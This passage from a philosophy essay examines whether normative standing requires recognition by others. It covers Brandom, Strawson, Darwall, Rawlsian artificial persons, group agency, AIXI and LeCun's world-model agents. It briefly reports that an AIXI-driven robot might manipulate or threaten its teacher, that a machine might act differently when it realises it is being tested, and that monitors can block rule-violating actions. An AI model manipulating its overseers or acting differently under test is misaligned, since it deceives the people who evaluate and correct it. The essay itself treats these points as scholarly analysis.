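Scorekeeping is Brandom's name for the way people keep track of what each speaker is committed and entitled to. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, Brandom (2018) says that someone who makes a claim uses her authority to make herself responsible. To understand her is to know what she has committed herself to, what would entitle her to it, and what is incompatible with it. People keep score for every speaker, including themselves, by how they treat one another.

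Anyone committed to a penny's being copper is also committed to its being metal. By contrast, the penny's colour may entitle someone to say that it is copper without obliging her to say so. Someone committed to its being steel can't be entitled to the claim that it is copper, though she might be committed to both if she is confused.

Speakers are usually entitled to their claims by default. If they had to justify every claim before making it, they would need reasons for their reasons and could never begin. But if someone properly challenges a claim, the speaker has to give a reason for it or refer the challenger to somebody who can.

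Suppose Anna and Ben are looking for copper coins for a school experiment. Anna picks up a penny dated 2015. Ben knows that the Royal Mint has made pennies from copper-plated steel since 1992, but Anna doesn't. Ben hasn't looked at the date yet, and Anna has never thought about whether magnets attract copper. The table gives the entries for Anna on each of their sheets.

| Move | Anna's sheet | Ben's sheet | Where they differ |
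|---|---|---|---|
| Anna says, "This penny is copper." | Committed to: it is copper. Entitled: yes. | Committed to: it is copper; a magnet won't pick it up. Entitled: yes, by default. | Ben has entered a consequence that Anna has not. |
| Ben says, "Then a magnet won't pick it up." Anna supposes not. | Committed to: it is copper; a magnet won't pick it up. Entitled: yes. | No change. | Nowhere. |
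| Ben sees the date and says, "But pennies this new are steel inside." | Same commitments. Entitled: yes, because of the colour. | Same commitments. Entitled: not unless she can answer. | Whether she is entitled. |
| Anna says, "Look at the colour." | No change. | Same commitments. Entitled: no, because plated steel looks the same. | Whether she is entitled. |
| Ben holds a magnet to the penny, and it sticks. Anna says, "All right, it's steel." | Committed to: it is steel. Entitled: yes. | Committed to: it is steel. Entitled: yes. | Nowhere. |

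After Anna's opening claim, Ben's sheet already contains a commitment that she has never considered. He thinks she has it because it follows from what she said. If she had replied that a magnet picks up any metal, he would have kept that entry and added a second commitment that conflicted with it.

Ben's challenge is also a claim, so it goes in his column on both sheets, and Anna could ask how he knows. He might refer her to the Royal Mint. If he turned out to have invented the part about steel, Anna would get her entitlement back. She would also have got it back if the penny had been from 1985, when the Mint still used bronze that was about 97 per cent copper, because the magnet would not have picked it up and her point about the colour would have been a good answer.

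A football match has an official score, which may differ from what the fans remember. Anna and Ben have only their two sheets, with no third sheet where they can look up the right answer. When the two differ, they can settle the difference by giving reasons or fetching a magnet.

### From score sheets to representation

Brandom begins with commitments and the reasoning that connects them, whereas Descartes began with ideas that stand for things. In Brandom's view, which he calls inferentialism, a sentence gets its content from its role in reasoning, where people can give it as a reason or ask for reasons for it. He must then explain how a claim can be *about* anything, such as a particular penny.

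In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom looks for the explanation in the differences between score sheets. Suppose that, before Ben gets out the magnet, Cara asks him for a steel coin. Ben could tell her, "Anna thinks that this penny is copper," and Anna would accept that report of her opinion. Or he could say, "Anna thinks, of one of the steel coins, that it is copper." Anna would reject that, because she does not think the penny is a steel coin. In the second report, Ben takes the description "one of the steel coins" from his own commitments and the rest from Anna's.

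The report with "of" is more useful to Cara because it tells her what Anna's claim is about in terms Cara can use, whether or not Anna would use them. Cara can now look for a steel coin in Anna's copper pile. On Brandom's account, talk of representation serves this purpose. People need to get information from one another's claims, and they have to separate what someone says from what she is talking about only because their commitments differ.

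A claim can also be wrong about the thing it represents. In his lectures on Hegel, Brandom says that a claim is responsible to what it represents, meaning that the thing represented sets the standard for whether the claim is correct. He compares two kinds of incompatibility to explain how people come to treat things as standards. No animal can be both a mammal and a reptile, whereas a person can believe that an animal is both but ought not to.

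Suppose she thinks a platypus is a mammal because it has fur and feeds its young on milk, and a reptile because it lays eggs. She has to give up one of these beliefs, and in doing so she may discover that laying eggs does not rule out being a mammal. Looking back, she can distinguish how the platypus seemed to her from how it was all along. Brandom calls this looking back "recollection". He thinks it is how people come to treat appearances as appearances *of* something.

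Recollection does not obviously require other people. The isolated robot did something similar when it remeasured its rocks and stopped relying on the readings it took on cold days. Brandom would reply that unless someone else has authority over what "S" requires, the robot can resolve any conflict as it likes, or decide that there isn't one. But this reply assumes that the rocks and the gripper can't limit what the robot may reasonably conclude, and Pettit's account of rules gives some reason to think they can.

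Scorekeeping may also depend on a simpler kind of representation. To keep score, Ben has to see the penny and hear what Anna says, and he may mishear her. Brandom can reply that hearing is only a reliable response, like a parrot's, until the hearer can use it in reasoning. Burge, who holds that a toad can misjudge a distance, would say that animals represented things long before anyone gave reasons. The two views are partly compatible, because Brandom says he is explaining the content of thoughts that language can express, not the sentience we share with other animals. But if Burge is right about perception, Brandom has reversed Descartes's order of explanation only for thoughts that language can express.

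### Whether the account is circular

A ten-pound note is worth ten pounds because people take it to be. Brandom makes a similar claim about norms in general, that performances are correct or incorrect because people take them to be. Gideon Rosen, whose 1997 criticism Hattiangadi summarises, sees no sensible way to understand this claim. People can take a note to be worth ten pounds because they already have thoughts about value and exchange. Brandom can't assume such thoughts, since he wants to explain how any thought gets its content.

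Hattiangadi develops the point with Brandom's example, a community of early hominids who have norms but no language or concepts. They treat one another's performances as wrong by hitting each other with sticks. One of them, John, points at something and makes the sound "That's red." Another, Emma, becomes disposed to hit him in some circumstances and not in others, and one day she does. She may be punishing him for breaking a commitment to say "That's not blue", or a commitment to say "That's not grue".

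Emma can't have had either commitment in mind, because she can't think yet. Her disposition to hit John doesn't distinguish between them, because Brandom argued that a pattern of punishment fits many rules. If she does grasp what John is committed to, and hits him because he has violated it, then she is applying a rule about what follows from what he said, and we can ask what makes her application correct. Hattiangadi concludes that Brandom cannot escape the gerrymandering argument without running into the regress.

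Brandom allows for punishments other than hitting. The hominids might punish John by taking away his right to join a feast. But then they have to treat him as having lost that right, which raises the question of what this treatment consists in. If it consists in hitting him when he turns up, the same problem arises again.

One reply is that a community has norms if the best way to interpret its members' behaviour is that they take one another to be committed. An anthropologist visiting a distant village interprets people in roughly this way, using her own standards where their behaviour fits several interpretations. But the first community had no outsider to interpret it. Hattiangadi objects that if its members' commitments depend on how we interpret them, our explicit thoughts must come before their implicit practice, the opposite of what Brandom wanted to show.

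A defender could say that no interpreter had to be present, just as volcanoes could erupt before there were geologists to describe them. Brandom insists that the members' own activity, not the theorist's, gives their performances content. But then something about the first community has to make one interpretation right without an interpreter, and he has argued that neither its members' past behaviour nor their dispositions can do this.

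The first community raises another problem, which is easier to solve. If Ben needs authority before his recognition can give Anna hers, and Anna needs authority before she can give Ben his, it seems that neither could ever get it. Brandom answers that they acquire it together. Two playing cards can hold each other up although neither could stand alone. This is a good answer about authority, but it doesn't help with Emma, whose attitude towards John needs a definite content before there are any norms to give it one.

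Perhaps Brandom never meant to build norms out of anything else. He says his account is normative all the way down, and most of *Making It Explicit* is about how a practice that already has norms gives sentences their content. Hattiangadi considers this reading charitable in one way but very uncharitable in another, because Brandom also promised to answer Wittgenstein's problem and explained attitudes by dispositions to punish. She thinks philosophers should give dispositional theories another chance.

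The modest reading is easier to defend, but it limits what recognition can explain. Recognition can then explain how Anna, who can already make promises, comes to owe Ben a lift, but not how any creatures came to be able to owe each other anything.

### When everyone is wrong together

If the only scores are the ones people keep, it may seem that a claim everybody accepts could not be false. Jürgen Habermas doubted that Brandom had secured the objectivity of concepts. In *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, Brandom called this scepticism understandable, then defended his account.

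Part of the defence is Brandom's distinction between whether a speaker was entitled to make a claim and whether the claim is true. If the Royal Mint had secretly switched to steel, everyone who called a new penny copper would have been entitled to say so, but wrong. Scorekeepers can make sense of this because "The penny is copper" and "Everyone thinks the penny is copper" have different consequences. If the penny is copper, a magnet won't pick it up, but nothing about magnets follows from what everyone thinks.

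This shows that people who keep score do not confuse truth with agreement, but it does not explain how a whole community could be wrong about what a word requires. Two robots with the same corroded contact could challenge each other and keep score for years, and both would still record the dark rock as an S rock. They can be wrong only if "S" requires something that neither has ever recorded.

Brandom says that Anna is responsible to the real content of "copper", not to her own conception of it. The same must be true of the people who correct her, since each of them also has only a conception. If the way copper actually behaves settles the real content, a community can be wrong, but a lone robot might also be responsible to the way its rocks are. If instead the real content depends on how people *ought* to assess one another's claims, Brandom has explained one norm by another. He is willing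 to do that, but it leaves him without an argument that Lewis or Burge would have to accept that a mind needs other minds to make mistakes.

### The three tests

Anna passes the error test because the penny seemed to her to be copper and was not. According to the model, she may also be wrong about what she has committed herself to, as she would have been if she had insisted that magnets pick up copper. The objections cast doubt on whether other people are *necessary* for this difference.

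The mutual recognition model does better than self-legislation on the binding test, because only Ben can release Anna from her promise to drive him to the station, whereas the novelist can release herself from her resolution. Anna also authorised Ben to judge her, so his verdict is more than an outside observer's assessment, such as the geologist's grading of the robot's log.

Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, doubts that a commitment in Brandom's sense is normative. He argues that Brandom is wrong to liken commitment to obligation and entitlement to permission. One difference appears in the case of the penny. We normally assume that anyone obliged to do something is also permitted to do it, but on Ben's sheet Anna was still committed to her claim after she had lost her entitlement to it. Anna plainly has an obligation in the case of the lift to the station, so the doubt matters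 less there than for assertions, where being committed may amount to little more than having said something with consequences.

Anna might also stop recognising Ben. She would still owe him the lift, but he would gain no new authority over her. If she stopped recognising everybody, she would lose the power to give her word, which is a serious loss. But this gives her a reason to go on recognising people only if she wants to keep that power, so this "ought" is instrumental.

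Two people who recognise each other pass the standing test, because mutual recognition consists in the authority to make oneself responsible and to hold the other responsible. The isolated robot fails it, because nobody has the authority to hold it to anything. Adding a second robot would not be enough by itself. If the second robot throws the dark rock on the reject pile, the throw is a challenge only if the second robot treats the first as able to answer, and the first treats the second as having a say in what counts as an S rock. If the first robot just puts the rock back, as it would if the wind had moved it, neither has recognised the other.

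## Whether recognition creates standing or responds to it

Harriet Jacobs, who escaped from slavery in North Carolina, wrote in *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* (1861) that her grandmother baked crackers at night and sold them, hoping to buy her children's freedom. When she had saved three hundred dollars, her mistress borrowed the money and promised to repay it soon, but died without doing so. The executor told her that the estate was insolvent and that the law did not allow him to pay her. He kept a silver candelabra that the mistress had bought with the money.

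Almost everyone would now say that the mistress owed the grandmother three hundred dollars, which is hard to explain if recognition creates standing. The grandmother was in fact well respected in her town, but suppose that nobody there had ever regarded her as someone who could be owed money, and that the mistress promised to repay her as a rider might promise a horse a carrot. On the recognition model, the mistress would then have owed her nothing, and society's refusal to recognise her would have made it impossible for anyone to break a promise to her.

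If recognition instead *responds* to standing, the mistress ignored a claim that the grandmother already had. Something about the grandmother must then have given her that claim, such as her ability to make and keep agreements. A lone mind might have the same ability.

### Replies on behalf of the recognition model

A defender of the model could point out that other enslaved people recognised her. That would give her standing among them, but not a claim against the mistress. If a group's recognition could create claims against outsiders, the members of a cult could give their leader authority over the neighbours.

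Brandom gives later generations a large part in settling what earlier people were committed to, so their recognition of the mistress may be enough. But they think that she owed the money at the time, and it would be odd if her debt had depended on whether anyone would one day read about it.

A better reply is that the mistress *ought* to have recognised her. This seems right, but it means an obligation existed before any recognition did, and we still have to ask what about the grandmother made it hold.

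Recognition clearly creates something, since without it the grandmother could not sue and nobody with power would listen to her complaint. The model may be right that she needs recognition to press a claim, but wrong that she needs it to have one.

But the grandmother's case does not show that a lone mind could have standing, because she had lived among other people all her life and learned from them what a promise is.

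### Potential members of a "we"

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars proposed a view between these two in "Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man" (1962). He wrote that to think of a creature as a person is to think of it as an actual or potential member of a community whose members each think of themselves as belonging to it. Sellars thought this community was once the tribe, had almost become the whole of humanity, and could come to include all rational beings.

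Daniel Dennett's "Conditions of Personhood" (1976) lists Sellars among the philosophers who have held some version of the idea that treating something as a person partly makes it one. But the word "potential" weakens the idea considerably, because Jacobs's grandmother was a potential member of the mistress's "we" even while the mistress excluded her.

It is less clear in what sense a Crusoe who has been alone since birth is a potential member. Suppose a stranger lands on his island and drinks from his only spring. If Crusoe could immediately object, propose that they take turns, and keep to the arrangement, then he had lacked only company, like the chess player without an opponent. If he would first need years of teaching, then he was a potential member only in the sense that a newborn baby is.

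Sellars would probably have grouped Crusoe with the baby. In the same essay he says that thinking requires common standards, which relate what one person thinks to what anyone ought to think. He believed that individuals get these standards from a group. This is a form of the social view, so it faces the objection that an individual can also check his judgements against one another and against the world.

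Sellars also looked for a community that one could belong to without meeting anyone. According to a discussion of his ethics quoted by coop veit, a contributor to an online forum, anyone who thinks of herself as rational implicitly thinks of herself as subject to the same standards of belief as every other rational being. This might place even a lone thinker in a community of all rational beings, but Sellars reportedly despaired of completing the argument. Sharing standards of belief also seems too weak a tie to create obligations between thinkers. An astronomer in medieval Persia and one in modern Chile both ought to believe what their observations support, but this does not mean that either owes the other anything.

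### Resentment and demands

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson approached the question through people's feelings about how others treat them. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. Some excuses, such as "he didn't see you", show that there was nothing to resent. Others, such as "he's only a small child", show that he is not yet someone to resent. In the second kind of case, we take what Strawson calls the objective attitude and think about how to manage or train him instead of arguing with him.

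On this account, a person has standing if others can fittingly resent her and she can fittingly resent others. Some readers take Strawson to mean that to be responsible is to be held responsible by other people. Jay Wallace instead says that someone is responsible if it would be *fair* to hold her responsible, which handles the case of Jacobs's grandmother better. Strawson himself observed that we can take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults, for instance to avoid the strain of dealing with them as equals. So the mistress's attitude was not evidence that the grandmother lacked anything required for standing.

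Stephen Darwall developed a related view in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). Suppose someone is standing on your foot. You could tell him that your foot hurts and that the world would be better with less pain in it. That reason would apply equally to anyone who could move him. Or you could demand that he get off. In making the demand, you presuppose that you have the authority to make it and that he can accept it, make the same demand of himself, and act on it. Darwall calls this ability second-personal competence. You can't hold someone who lacks it accountable, though you may be able to push him off your foot.

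Slaveholders often relied on enslaved people's ability to understand and follow rules, but denied them the standing that came with it. In a speech in 1852, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, said that Virginia punished seventy-two crimes with death if a black man committed them, but only two of them if a white man did. He took this as an admission that the slave was a moral and responsible being, since nobody passes such laws for cattle. If slaveholders could blame an enslaved man for breaking a rule, they had no good reason to deny that he could blame them too.

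Darwall's view requires both competence and someone to address. Crusoe may have the competence on his own, if he can demand something of himself and blame himself for not doing it. But he also needs to understand that another person could make the same demand with equal right, and it is hard to say how he would have learned this. If he does understand it, he is ready to make demands of other people and answer theirs even before the stranger lands, although there is nobody to exchange them with until then.

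### Moral status that grows out of relations

Some philosophers go further than the recognition model and deny that moral status depends on what an individual is like. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, criticises the usual way of arguing about moral status, which is to establish that a being has some property, such as the capacity to suffer, and then claim that anything with that property has moral status. He objects that we can't observe the property directly and can't look up which properties matter. The usual argument also doesn't help us understand why people who know that Paro, a robotic seal for the elderly, is a machine still stroke it and talk to it.

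Coeckelbergh proposes that moral status arises from the relations in which we meet a being and how it appears to us. David Gunkel connects this with the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought that another person's face makes a claim on us before we have worked out what kind of thing she is. Levinas meant only human faces, but Coeckelbergh leaves open whether some robots could come to have a "face" too.

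Coeckelbergh's theory is about moral status, and users' affection for Paro does not enable it to keep a promise or object when they break one. Even as a theory of moral status, it has difficulty explaining what was wrong with seeing enslaved people as property, as many slaveholders did. Coeckelbergh allows that some ways of seeing a being are better than others, and he wants us to judge them case by case. But the obvious criticism of the slaveholders is that they failed to see something that was there, and that criticism relies on the properties he wanted to do without.

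In an earlier paper, *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, Coeckelbergh (2009) applies a similar idea to responsibility, which is closer to normative standing. He argues that we never have access to other people's mental states, even in court, so we ascribe responsibility according to how people appear and perform. He thinks we may ascribe "virtual" responsibility to robots in the same way, as long as any blame or punishment is virtual too. He is right about the evidence courts use, but jurors who convict on appearances can convict the wrong person. They treat the appearances as evidence of what the defendant did and intended, not as what makes her guilty.

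A relational view can also be about who can wrong whom. In *Relational nonhuman personhood*, Delon holds that to be a person is to stand in relations where one can wrong others or be wronged by them, and he extends this to animals that lack moral competence. If he is right, someone who neglects her cat wrongs the cat itself. But the cat cannot hold her to anything, so some persons in Delon's sense lack normative standing.

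### Artificial persons

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) defend the opposite approach in *Artificial Persons*. They argue that a being with two particular capacities has a claim to our respect whether or not we choose to give it, and that a machine with no feelings or experiences could have both capacities.

These capacities come from John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993). Rawls thought that people in a free society will always disagree about religion, morality and the nature of the mind, so the principles by which they govern one another should rest on ideas that all reasonable citizens can accept. He therefore left souls and consciousness out of his political conception of a person and based it on "two moral powers". Someone has the first, a sense of justice, if she can understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them, and act from them. She has the second, the capacity for a conception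 of the good, if she can form, revise and pursue a view of what makes her life worthwhile.

For Rawls, a person counts as a full and equal member of society if and only if she has both powers to a minimum degree. He calls such a person a "self-authenticating source of valid claims", meaning that she can make claims on her society's institutions in her own right. He contrasts her with a slave. A slave society may forbid cruelty to slaves, but it does so for the sake of the owners or public order, not because the slaves have any claim to better treatment.

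Howells-Whitaker and Lazar explain why these two powers matter by asking what people need to cooperate. Someone with only a sense of justice would keep to fair terms but want nothing from the arrangement, while someone with only a conception of the good would have aims but not accept that other people's claims counted. The powers also make people fit to justify themselves to one another. A sense of justice enables Anna to offer Ben terms he could reasonably accept, and she owes him a justification because he has aims that she might frustrate.

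Neither power seems to require experience. Understanding and applying a principle are cognitive abilities. Acting *from* a principle sounds more like a matter of feeling, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think Rawls wanted to exclude unreliability rather than a lack of warmth. A party is unreliable in this sense if it defends free speech while it is weak and bans its opponents' newspapers once it has won. One could test a machine for this by putting it in the majority in some simulated votes and in the minority in others, though they acknowledge that it might behave differently if it realised it was being tested.

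However, reliability may not be enough for commitment. One mechanism they list for keeping a machine to its principles is a monitor that blocks any action that would violate them. Such a machine may be no more committed to its principles than the dieter who locked up the biscuits was to her diet. They also make a better suggestion, which is to look inside the machine to see whether the principles play a part in its reasoning.

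Howells-Whitaker and Lazar support their claim about the second power with the example of an artist who cares only about her work and not about whether she is happy. She clearly has a conception of the good, although feelings are not part of it. A critic may reply that she could still be happy or miserable, whereas nothing can go well or badly for a machine that feels nothing. They answer that some theories of welfare do not require feeling, and that in any case Rawls based citizens' claims on their freedom to set and revise their own aims. He explicitly denied that wanting something more intensely gives someone a stronger claim to it.

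### What follows if they are right

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think that any current AI system is a person. Language models can discuss moral theory well, but they behave too inconsistently, and nobody yet knows how to turn their understanding into wise action. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider it fanciful that today's systems could pursue a conception of the good over something like a human lifespan. They expect that designers would have to aim deliberately for the two powers, which would not simply emerge as models improve.

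A person must also persist. Rawls described citizens who exercise their powers over a complete life. A copy of a model that runs for a few minutes might conceivably feel something, but it could hardly keep a commitment or revise a plan of life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar therefore look for personhood only in systems with memory, stable dispositions and lasting commitments.

They consider four responses to the possibility of artificial persons:

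- **Revise** Rawls's conception by adding that persons must be sentient.
- **Reject** his conception and adopt one that takes a stand on the nature of the mind. Lazar briefly defended this option in 2023.
- **Extend** the existing rights and duties of human citizens to artificial persons, with minor changes.
- **Rethink** what citizens owe one another in a society that contains such different kinds of person.

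They argue against revising by imagining a machine that has both powers but no experience, until an upgrade makes it as sentient as a shrimp. If persons must be sentient, the upgrade turns it from something with the moral status of a chair into a full citizen. Requiring human-level sentience would avoid this, but a machine with both powers that fell just short would still have no claims. Letting rights increase with sentience would create a caste system, in which a person who feels little pleasure or pain might have fewer rights than her neighbours.

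Rejecting Rawls's conception would impose a disputed theory of the mind on citizens who could reasonably deny it. Extending existing rights overlooks how different artificial persons might be. If one of them can make a thousand copies of itself before an election and merge them again afterwards, "one person, one vote" no longer determines how many votes it should have. The paper tentatively favours rethinking the principles, but does not work out new ones.

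Their most forceful argument concerns a society in which machines with both powers have worked alongside people and kept to fair terms. When the machines ask for a share of what they helped produce, the people reply that only beings with experiences can have one. This resembles what the executor did with the candelabra, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not treat the cases as equivalent, because it is far more obvious that all human beings are equals. They challenge their opponents to say what experience would add to a machine's ability to cooperate. An opponent could accept that it adds nothing and still deny that the ability to cooperate makes someone a person.

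### The two powers without fellow citizens

A being that had always been alone could perhaps have a conception of the good. A born Crusoe might decide to explore the whole island, find after some years that he would rather build a garden, and change his plans. Most people's conceptions of the good include attachments to others, but Rawls's definition doesn't seem to require them.

It is harder to see how Crusoe could have a sense of justice, because fair terms of cooperation hold between people. But Rawls required only the capacity for a sense of justice, whether or not it was exercised, and so he included children who had yet to develop it. That standard is too generous for normative standing, which would require Crusoe to be able to deal fairly with the stranger as soon as they could understand each other.

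A human being who grew up alone would probably not be ready. The isolated robot might be, because engineers could have built it to understand and act on principles of fairness before they sent it to the plain. If such a robot is possible, a duplicate could also form by chance, and the account of the two powers does not require a being to have acquired them from others. Someone who thinks that principles of fairness have no content outside a shared practice would deny that the duplicate understood any such principles.

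Even if the robot has both powers, it has no institutions to make claims on and nobody to owe a justification to. Rawls also thought that questions of justice arise only among beings who are roughly equal in power and need one another's help, and the robot has so far managed without help. If a second robot arrives and starts taking its rocks, the first will have a claim to fair treatment, even if the second never recognises it. On this view, the second robot's arrival makes claims between them possible, and the powers each already had determine whether it can have such claims.

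### What a company has to do for itself

Companies show how standing can depend both on what others confer and on what an agent is like. Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, compares companies with artificial agents, using Christian List and Philip Pettit's account of agency. On this account, an agent represents how things are, has aims for how they should be, and acts to make things match those aims. To be responsible, it must also face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge what is at stake, and have control over which option it takes.

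A group does not meet these conditions just because its members do. Suppose Anna, Ben and Cara run a small company with an old cutting machine. They agree that the company should buy a safety guard if and only if the machine is dangerous and the guard would prevent injuries.

| | Is the machine dangerous? | Would a guard prevent injuries? | Should the company buy one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
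| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority verdicts are inconsistent even though each director's views are consistent. If an employee asked why there was no guard, the company could not give a reason that fitted its own conclusions. List and Pettit argue that a group needs a procedure to prevent this. The directors could, for example, vote only on the first two questions and let the results settle the third. The company would then buy the guard, although two of its three directors think it should not. It would have a view of its own that it could defend to the employee.

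Legislators can confer legal personhood, but they can't supply this kind of organisation by passing a law. A company whose directors never meet may owe money yet be unable to make or keep a promise. An unregistered village cricket club can't sign a contract in its own name under English law, but it can promise to tidy up after a match, and the villagers can reasonably complain to it if it doesn't.

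Laukyte argues that artificial agents that meet the conditions under which we grant rights to groups should have similar rights, fitted to their abilities. She thinks it would be inconsistent to refuse them only because they are not human. She also requires agents to interact, but she treats every agent as interacting simply by acting in an environment. The isolated robot is a counterexample, since it acts on its surroundings every day without affecting another agent.

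A more important limit of the comparison is that a company's standing depends on people who already have standing. A company can have standing without any feelings of its own, but when it must answer for a broken promise, its directors answer on its behalf, and they already know what a promise is. Laukyte notes that List and Pettit themselves seem to reject the parallel with machines, though she thinks this is because they had only a very simple robot in mind.

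A legislature could make the isolated robot the legal owner of its log and rocks. But if the robot could not understand a complaint about the dark rock, someone else would still have to answer on its behalf.

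## Artificial agents with a world model and an objective

Computer scientists have described machines that closely resemble the isolated robot. In these designs, a single agent learns a model of its surroundings and acts to pursue an objective, such as collecting reward. Other agents matter only because the model has to predict what they will do.

### AIXI

The purest example is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI and its environment take turns. In each cycle AIXI acts, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a number called the reward. AIXI has no other source of information. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing its actions in one line:

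aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The parts have these meanings:

- **k** is the current cycle and **m** is the last one in AIXI's life. In cycle k, the action is aₖ, the observation is oₖ and the reward is rₖ.
- **q** is a computer program that could be producing everything AIXI observes, and **U** is a universal machine, which can run any program. The equation keeps only the programs that would respond to AIXI's actions with exactly these observations and rewards. A program that conflicts with what AIXI has already observed therefore drops out.
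- **ℓ(q)** is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves its weight, so AIXI begins by treating simple environments as more likely than complicated ones.
- **rₖ + … + rₘ** is the total reward from now on.
- Each **Σ** before the bracket averages over what the environment might return, and each **max** picks the best action. They alternate because AIXI will see each result before it acts again, much as a chess player plans a different move for each reply.
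- **arg max** means that AIXI takes whichever action gives the highest total.

Suppose the isolated robot worked this way, with one cycle left, and only two programs fitted everything it had observed. One is 10 bits long and the other is 12, so the first has four times the weight, giving them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. (Realistic programs would be much longer.) If the first is right, marking the dark rock "S" will bring a reward of 1 and leaving it unmarked will bring 0. If the second is right, marking it will bring 0 and leaving it unmarked will bring 3. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for marking the rock and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for leaving it unmarked, so the robot marks it.

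*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a preprint, treats AIXI as the upper limit of intelligence in the sense that no other agent gets more reward on average when simpler environments count for more. AIXI does not get the most reward in every environment. No computer can run it exactly, but approximations have learned to play Pacman, noughts and crosses and a simple form of poker without being given the rules.

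AIXI is in much the same position as Descartes's meditator. One program on its list might simulate a plain full of rocks, and a longer one might simulate a demon who always sends the same observations and rewards that the plain would produce. AIXI could then never find evidence for one program over the other, but it would not need any, because the same actions would be best under both.

AIXI also treats other people as parts of a program. Hutter imagines a walking robot with AIXI for a brain, and says that it would need a teacher at first, because it would know almost nothing about the world and would otherwise run out of battery. But AIXI would treat the teacher as one more source of reward, and Hutter says it might manipulate or threaten the teacher. AIXI's stance towards everyone thus resembles Strawson's objective attitude. Hutter also asks how AIXI would deal with another AIXI, one of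 several social questions he thought needed more study. The formula doesn't readily settle this, because AIXI considers only environments that could run on a computer, which rules out a second AIXI.

AIXI's preference for short programs does not answer Kripke's sceptic. A program for addition is usually shorter than one for quaddition, but a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and a language with a single symbol for quaddition could reverse the order. AIXI also uses the preference to predict what it will observe next, which does not settle what the robot's own signs mean.

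### LeCun's six modules

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an agent that engineers might build, whereas AIXI is a definition. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wanted machines to learn more as animals do. His proposal has six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts how that state will change. A cost module scores each state for discomfort. An actor looks for the actions that should lead to the lowest cost, and a short-term memory stores states and their costs. A configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task, a role that Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes as executive control.

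If the robot watches a rock roll down a slope, its world model can usefully predict where the rock will stop, but not where every grain of dust will land. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, therefore predicts an abstract representation of what comes next and leaves out unpredictable detail.

According to lecture slides from Temple University, the cost module has a hard-wired part called the intrinsic cost and a trainable part called the critic. For example, the robot's designer might wire in a cost for a low battery, and the critic might learn that long walks at dusk tend to run the battery down.

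Engineers have built parts of this. In 2025 researchers at Meta trained a world model called V-JEPA 2 on video and used it to plan the movements of robot arms. Someone gave the system a picture of the desired result, and it searched for actions whose predicted outcome matched the picture. This tested the world model and the planning but not the hard-wired cost, since a person supplied the goal each time.

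LeCun then left Meta to start a company, AMI Labs. Fortune (2025) reported that it aimed to build systems that understand physics, keep a persistent memory and plan complex actions. Patience (2026), in *Yann LeCun’s AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round*, reported that it raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round and was targeting industry, robotics and healthcare. The funding shows that investors take world models seriously, but it doesn't show that the whole architecture works.

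### Low reward and being wrong

Training compares a world model's predictions with what happened and adjusts the model to reduce the difference, which engineers call the loss. This means a lone machine can be wrong. If the robot predicts that its sensor will read 6 at the dark rock tomorrow and the sensor reads 4, the prediction was false, however confident the robot was.

But that is an error about a reading, and the robot's marks are supposed to be about rocks. The corroded contact adds 2 to every reading on cold days, and a model trained on a year of readings will learn to predict the extra 2. On the next cold day it predicts 6, the sensor reads 6, and the loss is zero, although the rock is no more layered than before. The robot does better if it also has to predict how many layers its gripper will count, because the simplest model that predicts both instruments' readings probably represents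 layering and cold separately.

Models like LeCun's can also avoid error without learning anything, because they predict their own representations. If the perception module represented every rock the same way, the world model could predict the next representation perfectly. Engineers call this collapse and add terms to the training objective to prevent it.

Reward is even less like a verdict on whether something was right. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) contrasts it with the feedback in supervised learning, which includes the correct answer. Engineers trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on pictures from a thousand categories. After each guess, the training procedure supplied the right label, such as "badger" if AlexNet had guessed "panda". In reinforcement learning, the system gets only a number, not the action it should have taken instead.

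A system that learns by reinforcement can still make a kind of error about rewards. Many such systems keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow if they take action a in state s. After each action they correct the estimate by an amount that depends on the temporal-difference error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is how much the system expects to gain from the most promising next action, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot gets rewards for finding S rocks and puts the value of climbing a ridge at 2. It climbs and gets no reward, but from the top it sees a field of layered rocks and puts the value of walking on at 5. If γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, so the robot raises its estimate for climbing the ridge.

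The mistake in this example was the estimate, not the climb. A good action can go unrewarded, and a bad one can be rewarded by luck. Someone who plays the best available move in a hopeless game of chess will still lose, and AIXI could collect almost no reward in a harsh environment without ever choosing badly. Low reward can be evidence that something went wrong, but a reward of 0.3 is not itself false in the way an estimate can be.

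Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents in a minimal sense, because they learn to do things for the sake of what comes later, as the robot did when it learned to climb. AlexNet does not learn this way, because its guesses don't affect which picture comes next. Butlin also says agents are subject to norms, but by "norm" he means any non-arbitrary standard of better or worse performance, and the binding test requires much more than that.

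### An agent that controls its own reward

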